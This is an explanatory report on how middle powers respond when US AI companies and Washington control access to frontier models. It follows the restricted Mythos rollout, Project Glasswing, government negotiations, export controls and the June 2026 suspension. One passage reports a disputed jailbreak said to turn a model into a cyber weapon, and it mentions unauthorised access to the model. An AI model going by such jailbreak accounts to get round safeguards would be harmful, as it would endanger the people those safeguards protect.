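# How states without frontier AI developers respond when one country or company sets the standards

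## How a country or a company sets frontier AI standards

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make most of these models, and Chinese companies make the nearest rivals. Almost every other government is a customer, a regulator or a bystander. Its hospitals and ministries may come to rely on models whose developers in California decide which requests the models refuse and which foreigners may use them. Officials in Washington can overrule those decisions. How such governments respond is partly a matter of technology policy, but it is also part of an old question in international relations about what weaker states can do when someone else writes the rules.

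### Terms and borderline cases

A non-developer state is one whose own companies make no frontier models, though some may make weaker ones. Many of the non-developer states that have tried to gain a say are middle powers, meaning states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot impose terms on the United States or China. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, defines middle powers as states that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how others develop and govern AI. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* uses the term more narrowly, for advanced economies that have kept their options open, such as Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe. That definition would exclude a country like the United Arab Emirates, which Chatham House counts as a middle power but which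 has already sided with the United States.

Standards can be de facto or formal. A de facto standard is a rule or practice that others follow because a dominant actor uses it. No recognised body adopted it, so a government that dislikes it has no standards meeting or vote where it can object. A formal standard is a technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted under its voting rules. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from the two main international standards bodies on how an organisation should manage its AI systems.

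Several countries are hard to classify in this scheme. France has Mistral, which builds its own general-purpose models, but they are behind the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also points to Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft's money and customers. Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and works at the frontier, but Google bought the company in 2014 for around $500 million, a sale that Chatham House now calls a major strategic loss. Britain would count as a developer state based on where the researchers work, but not based on who owns the company. Ownership is the better test here because the owner decides on release and access.

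It is unclear how closely China rivals the United States in frontier AI. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. That figure predates Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, so it is a poor guide to the gap later in the year.

### Where the models, the chips and the money are

The usual count of models comes from the research group Epoch AI's database of "notable" models. Using a February 2026 snapshot, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credited the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and France, Britain, Canada and Hong Kong with one each. OpenAI alone had 19, more than twice as many as South Korea and the other four places combined. The totals rise as Epoch AI adds older models, and Brookings cites a later South Korean government count of 59 American,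 35 Chinese and eight South Korean models for the same year. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", since a model can qualify through citations or historical significance. South Korea's eight models therefore do not make it a developer state, and Brookings judges that Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese systems.

Computing power is at least as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the AI computing power installed since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership doesn't show who uses the chips, because most frontier developers train and run their models on chips they don't own,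 according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The one large exception to American control is manufacturing, where the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

American private investment in AI came to about $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure of $12.4 billion. Brookings, which reports both figures, notes that the Chinese one omits much state-directed funding. It also expects capital spending by the same five American companies to pass $700 billion in 2026, much of it on infrastructure for AI. Public spending on AI is also much lower in Europe than in the United States. Stanford HAI counted about $3.7 billion in European public contracts for AI from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion from Britain, while the American government put roughly $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants over the same years.

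### Setting a standard without a vote

When frontier AI development is concentrated, one country's or company's internal choices set the terms on which everyone else uses the technology. The most common way this happens is through the product itself. A developer trains its model to answer some requests and decline others, and publishes a usage policy, the contract terms that say what customers may do with it. In January 2024 OpenAI removed from its usage policies a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses, while keeping a ban on using its services to develop weapons. The change applied to customers abroad as well as in the United States, and no foreign parliament had a say in it. A state can pass a stricter law at home, but the company has already set the default.

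Decisions about access have a more direct effect. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model, in 2026. Such decisions determine which countries can study and use the strongest system and which have to wait. They also set a precedent for what counts as a trusted partner, based on criteria the company chooses.

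Safety frameworks, in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, spread mostly by imitation. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three set capability thresholds beyond which the developer must add stronger safeguards. At a summit in Seoul, also in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Mistral, Canada's Cohere and South Korea's Naver, promised to publish similar frameworks, and the EU later wrote the idea into its own rules. Britain, a state without a frontier developer, also helped the practice along by pressing leading developers to publish safety policies before its own summit in November 2023, though the companies chose the thresholds.

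Secrecy has also spread among developers. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 developers released 80 of 95 notable models without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data volume of several of their largest systems. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) attributes this to competition as much as to technical difficulty, because companies lose their lead by disclosing and can cite the risk of misuse as a respectable reason to withhold. A foreign regulator who wants more than the customary disclosure has to ask for information that leading developers have stopped providing.

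Export controls differ from these company practices because they are law. A government requires a licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign persons. Brookings notes that the American "foreign direct product" rules extend this requirement to some chip-making equipment made outside the United States with American technology. A manufacturer in a third country can therefore need Washington's permission to sell to another foreign country. For American companies the controls are legislation backed by courts and elections, but for the foreign manufacturer they are closer to a de facto standard, which it obeys to avoid losing American technology. The controls can also change quickly. In 2025 Washington imposed a licence requirement on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later reversed the decision.

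The "single actor" can therefore be a company, as when OpenAI rewrote its usage policy, or a government, as when Washington restricted the H20. A government can also act through a company, as with the June 2026 export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their digital infrastructure* (2025) had already described Washington and the large American technology companies as pressing other countries to choose between American and Chinese technology. A foreign government's deal with either Washington or a company may not bind the other, because a company can provide access only as long as its government allows, and a friendly government does not necessarily control a company's terms of use.

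### What middle powers can do about it

Chatham House identifies four possible responses: specialise, align, share sovereignty, or hedge. It omits complete self-sufficiency because it considers this out of reach even for the United States and China.

A state that specialises concentrates investment on one or two parts of the supply chain until others cannot do without them. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC. Chatham House suggests trading such a position for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. But nobody knows which component will matter in the 2030s, and a foreign buyer can acquire the asset, as happened with DeepMind. American export rules further weaken a state's bargaining position where they already cover the equipment it supplies.

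Analysts disagree about how openly to use this kind of leverage. Winter-Levy argues that a position at a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable if progress is fast and there is a large "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their positions to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The two views may be closer than they look, because Washington may hesitate to cut off even a supplier that never makes a threat.

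Alignment means committing to one superpower's technology in return for access, security and lower costs. The Emirates did this from a position of some strength, offering capital and energy for access to advanced models and becoming the first international partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme. But an aligned state may have to adopt the superpower's rules and values even where they conflict with its own preferences. Chatham House advises such states to write access guarantees, and the conditions for suspending them, into bilateral agreements, though these clauses might not survive a national-security order.

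States that will not align and cannot specialise alone can pool sovereignty by buying computing power together, harmonising their rules and bargaining as a bloc. The EU has gone furthest, with a joint supercomputing programme and a single AI Act. Pooling makes it harder to isolate any one member, but members must trust each other and have some way to enforce what they agree. EU members also still rely overwhelmingly on American cloud services and frontier models.

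A hedging state mixes suppliers and builds its own capacity only where independence is essential. Japan uses Nvidia's chips and American cloud services, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank, and pays for Japanese-language models for government use. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them, make hedging cheaper. A foreign supplier also cannot easily withdraw a copy already on a ministry's own servers. But hedging takes skilled staff and careful procurement, and it can draw suspicion from every side. Dependence can also build up unnoticed through interfaces and data formats. If the advantage of frontier systems grows, a state that hedged with open-weight models will have kept its independence but will be using noticeably weaker systems.

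Whether that cost matters is disputed. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) objects mainly to the concessions that some advocates would have Europe make for American frontier models, including energy and permitting incentives for the large cloud companies. She regards the prediction of economic ruin without those models as part of a story about European backwardness that Europeans have accepted too readily.

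All four options deal mainly with what a state owns, buys or trades. States can also try to influence the rules directly in two ways. Chatham House does not focus on these, though it notes that states can exercise power by shaping standards and governing access. The first is to work through multilateral institutions, above all the United Nations, where small and large states have equal votes in the General Assembly. The second is to work through standards bodies, where national delegations can turn a company's practice into a formal standard, amend it, or write a different one.

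Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, sees international organisations as part of a "third path" between submission and self-sufficiency. States would aim for functional equivalence, in which each keeps its own regulatory and technical mechanisms instead of adopting one country's text, so long as they yield the same level of security and accountability. Tran argues that even someone with full access to a large model's parameters may be unable to say why it produced a given output, so trust has to come from audits, certification and disclosure procedures, and influence passes to whoever runs them. Tran thinks South Korea, Singapore and India could gain from this because they have technical capacity and dense ties to both superpowers. They can delay commitments, align selectively, or translate between rival sets of rules. However, a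 certification scheme has little force if developers can refuse auditors access and still sell the product.

Political leaders have described the problem in similar terms, most prominently Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. In *Davos 2026*, his January speech to the World Economic Forum, Carney (2026) said that the rules-based order had ruptured and that great powers now used economic integration as a weapon. Theories of hegemony claim that a state strong enough to set the rules of an international order, the hegemon, gets most others to follow them through some mixture of pressure, benefits and persuasion. Carney's account of the past fits that fairly well. He said that American hegemony had helped to provide public goods such as open sea lanes and a stable financial system, and that countries like Canada went along with the order while knowing that the strongest exempted themselves when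 it suited them. In his view, that bargain no longer works.

He advised middle powers to stop bargaining alone, arguing that a country that deals only bilaterally with a hegemon negotiates "from weakness" and competes with its peers to be the most accommodating. He also described the UN and the World Trade Organization as under threat, and preferred coalitions that form issue by issue among states with enough in common. On AI, he said that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", hyper-scalers being the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. He named no agreement or institution to achieve this. The coalitions he described in any detail concerned Ukraine, the Arctic, trade and critical minerals.

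## Companies decide which foreign institutions get their strongest models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic would choose the users through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, all with headquarters in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

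Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because, it said, the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls run on, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. An attacker with the model could do the same, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first, at least until the company had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

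Anthropic's claims about its own model had some outside support. The company let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examine Mythos soon after the announcement. On 15 April the British government told company leaders in an open letter that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model it had assessed, according to CNA's *Deutsche Bank CEO says 'everyone' trying to access Anthropic's Mythos*. Some industry experts still thought the fears were overstated.

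Apart from the British institute, few foreign governments or banks had access. In the same report from 20 April, several senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe said they knew of no European financial institution with access. No Indian company was on the published list either. The Next Web reported that when euro-area finance ministers discussed Mythos in Brussels on 4 May, none of their governments could use it. Yet banks, hospitals and power companies in those countries ran much of the software in which the model had found flaws.

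### The June extension

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after several weeks of work with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the American government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new organisations come from sectors such as power, water, healthcare and communications, and that many supply code that other organisations rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

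Anthropic did not list the countries in its announcement. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* named India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. A country's presence on the list is weak evidence that its government has access, because most of the new members were companies or nonprofits, though Anthropic confirmed that some were government organisations.

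Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. This was not a formal threshold, but it shows what kind of partner the company wanted. A cloud provider or a maker of network equipment easily reaches that figure, while the electricity grid of a country with five million people cannot, even if its failure would be a national emergency. Selecting by worldwide reach is a sensible way to protect the most people with a limited number of places, and it also favours countries that are home to global suppliers.

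The extension did not last long. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access. It later lifted the restriction, but foreign institutions were unsure for months whether they would get Mythos.

### How governments sought access, and what they got

On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, asked for all institutions to have access to Anthropic's Mythos, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse, according to Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos*. One source in the same report expected European banks to get access within days. A week later they were still waiting, and the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged the European Commission and European governments to make an official request to Anthropic "or rather the United States", as Canepa reported in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank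 says*. Theurer worried that firms could come to depend on state help to get a tool they needed for their own defence.

After asking Anthropic for access for weeks without success, the Commission sent officials to San Francisco on 28 May to put the request to the company's executives in person. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Glasswing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Give EU's Cybersecurity Agency Access To Mythos*. Further negotiations followed over what kind of access ENISA would have and how much, and Washington's June order complicated them further. The Commission did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to the preview. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that Anthropic by then had a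 newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

Euro-zone banks still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mid-July, according to CNA's *Canada regulator cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos in warning to banks*. The European Central Bank could not make Anthropic share the model, but it could give orders to the banks it supervised, and in early July it told them to fix AI-related gaps in their cyber defences by 31 October. Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks*, noted that the order also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. JPMorganChase and Goldman had received early access in the United States, so European lenders faced the same deadline as American competitors that had been able to test their systems with Mythos since the spring.

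Japan went through the US Treasury to get access to Mythos. Jiji Press's *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Japanese finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, at a meeting in Tokyo on 12 May that Japan's government and companies would have access within two weeks. The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI* added that the country's three largest banks were expected to be among the recipients. Bessent made this promise even though Mythos was the product of a private company, Anthropic, which had presented the choice of partners as its own.

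Japan also made preparations that did not depend on the promise. CNA's *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* reported that the country's financial regulator brought together 36 institutions, including the central bank and the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI. They were to agree on what to do when someone found a flaw and how to contain an attack they could not stop. The regulator later told banks to be ready to shut systems down as a last resort.

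Canada was more accommodating. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic a week after the announcement and called the restricted release "the responsible path", according to Global News' *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’* (2026). The federal banking regulator warned large banks and insurers by email that models like Mythos left them much less time to fix flaws. On 2 June Solomon announced that the government had joined Glasswing and could use Mythos through its national cybersecurity centre, as Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reported. He would not say which Canadian companies had access.

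India asked both Washington and Anthropic for access to Mythos, and its government waited longest. In late April it was seeking "equitable" access for Indian companies and did not want to favour some over others, according to Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos*. *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, compared the new danger to a threat of war, and that the software industry's association, Nasscom, asked to join Glasswing. The Indian Express' *Risk posed by Mythos* cites a source close to Anthropic who said people in the company believed "allied democracies" needed such defences. India is a democracy but not a treaty ally of the United States, and at that point Anthropic was not discussing access for the Indian government itself.

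A few Indian organisations, which Anthropic did not name, gained access to Mythos in the June extension, but the government did not. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (IANS, 2026) reported that by July the government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, was testing critical systems with other models, and that officials cited American export restrictions as an obstacle. The report put these models at 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities. Ten days earlier, the IT ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, had made the more modest claim that existing models could handle 60–70% of the testing work (Prokerala, *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model*, 2026). The remaining 30–40% may well include finding the flaws that only a stronger model can detect.

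CERT-In had access by early November, nearly seven months after the launch. Officials said it would send tests to the model slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). They had reason to be careful, since testing a national system with a foreign company's model can show that company where the system is weak.

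Britain started in the best position of the five because it had an institute whose tests were useful to both Anthropic and the government. But this gave it no right to later models. In September, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 either.

The sequence raises doubts about the advice that middle powers should bargain together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argued in June that earlier cyber crises had shown they were stronger when they did, and Carney had said much the same at Davos. Yet Canada, negotiating alone, had the model in eight weeks, while the EU, negotiating for 27 countries, took five months and got an older version. Canada's close intelligence ties with the United States may explain some of the difference. The EU also spent part of that time arguing over the terms, and may have won better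 ones. Still, nothing in this episode suggests that the bloc's size gave it much leverage with Anthropic or Washington.

### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision in September and restricted access less. On 1 September it designated GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework, and said that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, first to selected organisations and then more widely. It also planned to loosen those limits for some users through a programme called Daybreak.

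For most foreign customers, this is a much better arrangement than Anthropic's in April. A ministry can use Astra to draft documents or write code without first being selected by a company in San Francisco. But a bank supervisor trying to find out what an attacker could do needs the capabilities that OpenAI withheld. *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the French technology site BDM, reports that ENISA was testing Astra as well as Mythos 5 by 11 September, but this does not establish that ENISA could use those capabilities.

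Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. In June it released Fable 5, a more limited public version of Mythos. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals apply to the program for one of three levels of access, with fewer automatic blocks on cyber work. Existing Glasswing members move into the "Specialized Access" level. Security teams can now apply without an invitation, but Anthropic still sets the conditions and decides who meets them.

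### When armed forces depend on a foreign supplier

The supplier's usage policy and the refusals it trained into a model also apply to military buyers, for whom the stakes are higher. If the supplier runs the product as a service, it also controls where the product works and for how long. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) illustrates this with two cases involving satellites.

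In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in Crimea and washed ashore. They relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and Musk had decided not to activate it in that area. He wrote on X in September 2023 that Starlink had not been active around Crimea, and that he had refused an emergency request from "government authorities" to extend it to Sevastopol because SpaceX would then have been complicit in a major act of war.

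Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson originally wrote that Musk had ordered his engineers to switch off coverage that Ukraine already had. Isaacson later corrected this, saying the Ukrainians had wrongly believed that coverage reached Crimea. The corrected version better illustrates the risk for a military buyer. Ukraine planned an attack around a foreign product without knowing one of its limits, and could not make the supplier change it when it found out.

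The second case dates from the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026. Planet Labs, an American company that sells satellite images, announced that, at the White House's request, it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone. Gupta quotes Bloomberg's report that the company would release images only case by case, including for "urgent, mission-critical requirements" or when it judged release to be in the public interest. Planet Labs was following its government's wishes, whereas Musk had made his own decision, but the result would be much the same for a foreign army that needed the images.

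Gupta argues that AI systems make this dependence harder to see. A buyer knows which company supplied the model but may not know what the developer trained it to prioritise or refuse. India had a related problem with the French Rafale fighter. France kept the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare systems, so India needs French permission to make substantial changes, including fitting its own weapons. An operator can tell when a satellite link is missing, but a model that handles certain targets or regions badly may give a poor answer that the user mistakes for a good one.

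She also warns of a "soft kill switch", with which a supplier or its government could slow a system's responses or substitute an older model while denying that anything had changed. She gives no example of this happening, so it remains a possibility that a careful buyer should test for. Buyers could avoid much of this risk by running a model on their own hardware, but the model would keep the refusals its developer trained into it.

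The American military has more ways than a foreign one to respond when a supplier limits how its models can be used. In March 2026 the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought to bar the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in one court, but another refused to suspend the designation. The two sides later resumed talks, and reports suggested that the rules for classified military work would differ from those in Anthropic's standard products. A foreign defence ministry could stop buying from Anthropic, but it could not blacklist Anthropic in the company's largest market. If it kept buying, it would probably have to accept the standard terms.

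### Does restricted release protect everyone?

Musk defended refusing Ukraine much as the companies defend restricted release, by arguing that withholding a capability spares other people harm. In Anthropic's case there is good evidence for this. When a partner finds a flaw in Linux and the maintainers fix it, a hospital in Jakarta with no connection to Glasswing can install the fix too. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Solomon endorsed the approach before Canada had access, and so did Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, who said in April that everyone was trying to get the model but that it was right to limit access for now. Each additional user also increases the risk of theft or misuse, and Indian officials were alarmed in April by a report that unauthorised people had already gained access to Mythos.

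But shared repairs do not fix software that an institution wrote for itself, and banks especially have many such old systems. Theurer complained that, without running Mythos, German banks could not find out which of their weaknesses it would expose. Anthropic conceded much of this in June, when it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. An institution that joins late has less time for this work.

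The benefit of a head start also shrinks as other developers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. Three months later, OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating, although it kept the relevant capabilities from the public. By then, JPMorganChase had been using Mythos for five months, ENISA was just starting to use it, and CERT-In had not started. Restricted release protected people outside the programme too, but it protected those inside better and for longer.

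Anthropic's stated aims also went beyond protecting everyone. In its April announcement, the company argued that the new cyber capabilities made it more important for the United States and its allies to stay well ahead in AI. A government may share that aim, but one not counted as an ally has less reason to trust the company's judgement about who should wait.

The objection that excluded states had no say is strongest here. Anthropic's two announcements contain no procedure for a government to learn why the company refused it or to ask anyone else to review the decision. Governments instead sent officials to California, praised the company, or raised the matter with the US Treasury. Some of this seems to have worked, but it favours governments with good connections, and the security of a country's hospitals should not depend on its connections.

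A company could reply that in April no suitable body existed to decide, that setting one up would have taken months, and that a vote among all states would have included the governments whose hackers it feared. That is a fair answer to a demand for a worldwide vote, but a weaker one to a request for reasons and a review, which would not require giving the model to anyone who failed the security requirements. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually take over this kind of work, but six months later it was expanding its own programme. Even an independent body could have reviewed only the company's decisions, not the US government's decision in June to cut off foreign users.

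## Washington restricts foreign access to chips and models

The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of Mythos was Washington's second attempt in eighteen months to decide how much frontier AI other countries could have. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to buyers in any country, with exemptions for the countries the United States trusted most.

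### The AI Diffusion Rule

The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wrote the rule and decided to ration the chips because it saw both risks and benefits in exporting them. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that sending the means to build advanced AI abroad always carried some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer was an ally with strong controls. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips that they could not buy directly. But BIS also expected foreign companies to find good uses for AI that American ones would miss, and it thought American developers might need data centres abroad.

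The rule put countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost without limit. They included Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the EU (TRT World, 2025). China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, were in a middle tier that capped the total computing power each could import.

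The cap for 2025 to 2027 was equivalent to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips per country, the same for India as for Malta. A company based in a middle-tier country could get more by applying to BIS for the status of "national validated end user", which meant meeting American security conditions and reconsidering any business it did with embargoed countries. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) pointed out that one successful applicant could import more than six times as much computing power as the cap allowed its whole country. Companies without the status would have to compete for the national quota. An Indian data-centre operator that wanted to grow would therefore have had a strong reason to follow American security rules, regardless of what Indian law required.

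BIS also controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models. It wanted American developers to store weights abroad only under strict security. But the rule did not restrict ordinary foreign customers from using these models over the internet, since the weights stayed on the developer's servers.

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk", and said the two commissioners, responsible for technology and trade, looked forward to working with the next administration. The rule divided the EU, with France and Germany in the top tier and Poland, Portugal, Greece and 14 other members in the middle one. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members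 of the parliament complained that this undermined the single market, in which a company in Warsaw is supposed to be able to compete with one in Berlin on equal terms. Switzerland and India, unlike Poland, had no bloc to argue their case.

The objections were never really tested, because in May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told his officials not to enforce it. The Commission got what it wanted, but there is little reason to credit European diplomacy, since the new president was discarding his predecessor's policy. Middle-tier countries could again buy American chips without a cap, though BIS offered them no settled arrangement in its place. BIS also made it riskier for them to buy Chinese chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains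 that the agency warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, risked violating American export law.

### Two weeks in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. It set up a voluntary process for developers and the government to work together on the release of frontier models, but ten days later the government used compulsion instead.

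On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2026), the letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide Mythos or Fable to any foreign person anywhere in the world. That included foreign employees at the company's American offices. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans. Fable had been on sale for four days. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reported that the organisations in Project Glasswing also lost access to Mythos.

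The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's refusals. The demonstration Anthropic had seen exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Neither side published enough evidence to settle this. More than 120 security specialists signed an open letter against the directive.

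On 26 June a second letter from the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A foreign engineer at an American power company could use the model again, but a power company in Japan or Germany had no assurance of access.

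On the same day, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. It said it had shown the government what the models could do and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" before a wider release within weeks. Winter-Levy's account is harsher, saying in one place that the government "barred" OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public and in another that it "appeared to strong-arm" the company. The second wording is safer, since Mayer Brown describes a formal letter to Anthropic but only a request to OpenAI. Still, the request came two weeks after Commerce had shut down a competitor's best products, so OpenAI probably did not feel free to refuse.

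For foreign customers waiting for GPT-5.6, an informal request to the company had the same effect at first as an order. But an order has written terms and can be challenged in court, while an informal request gives a foreign government nothing to contest and lets the company present the delay as its own decision.

The government eventually lifted the restrictions on both companies. CEPA, a think tank on relations between the United States and Europe, wrote that Washington suddenly removed the Anthropic controls after several weeks of uncertainty to try to defuse the row. It also thought that the shutdown had hurt the people who defend computer systems, while Chinese competitors gained ground.

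### Remote use as an export

Export controls were an odd instrument for this purpose, because nothing had left the United States. A foreign customer of Anthropic sends a request to a data centre and receives an answer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how the Commerce Department could still claim authority. Export law covers information, which it calls "technology", as well as goods. It treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without a published draft or a request for comments. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

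Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model. Weights fit the law best, but a control on them would have applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some needed to repair the safeguards, and not to ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. Outputs fit less clearly. If an answer from the model contains information someone needs to build or use a controlled cyber tool, sending it abroad is arguably an export. But a ban on dangerous outputs would justify banning all foreign use only if the company's filters didn't work, which was in dispute. Access to the running model is the broadest category and has the weakest basis in earlier practice, yet this is what Anthropic understood the letter to cover.

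According to Mayer Brown, BIS had told companies in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The members who voted for it presumably thought that BIS lacked this authority.

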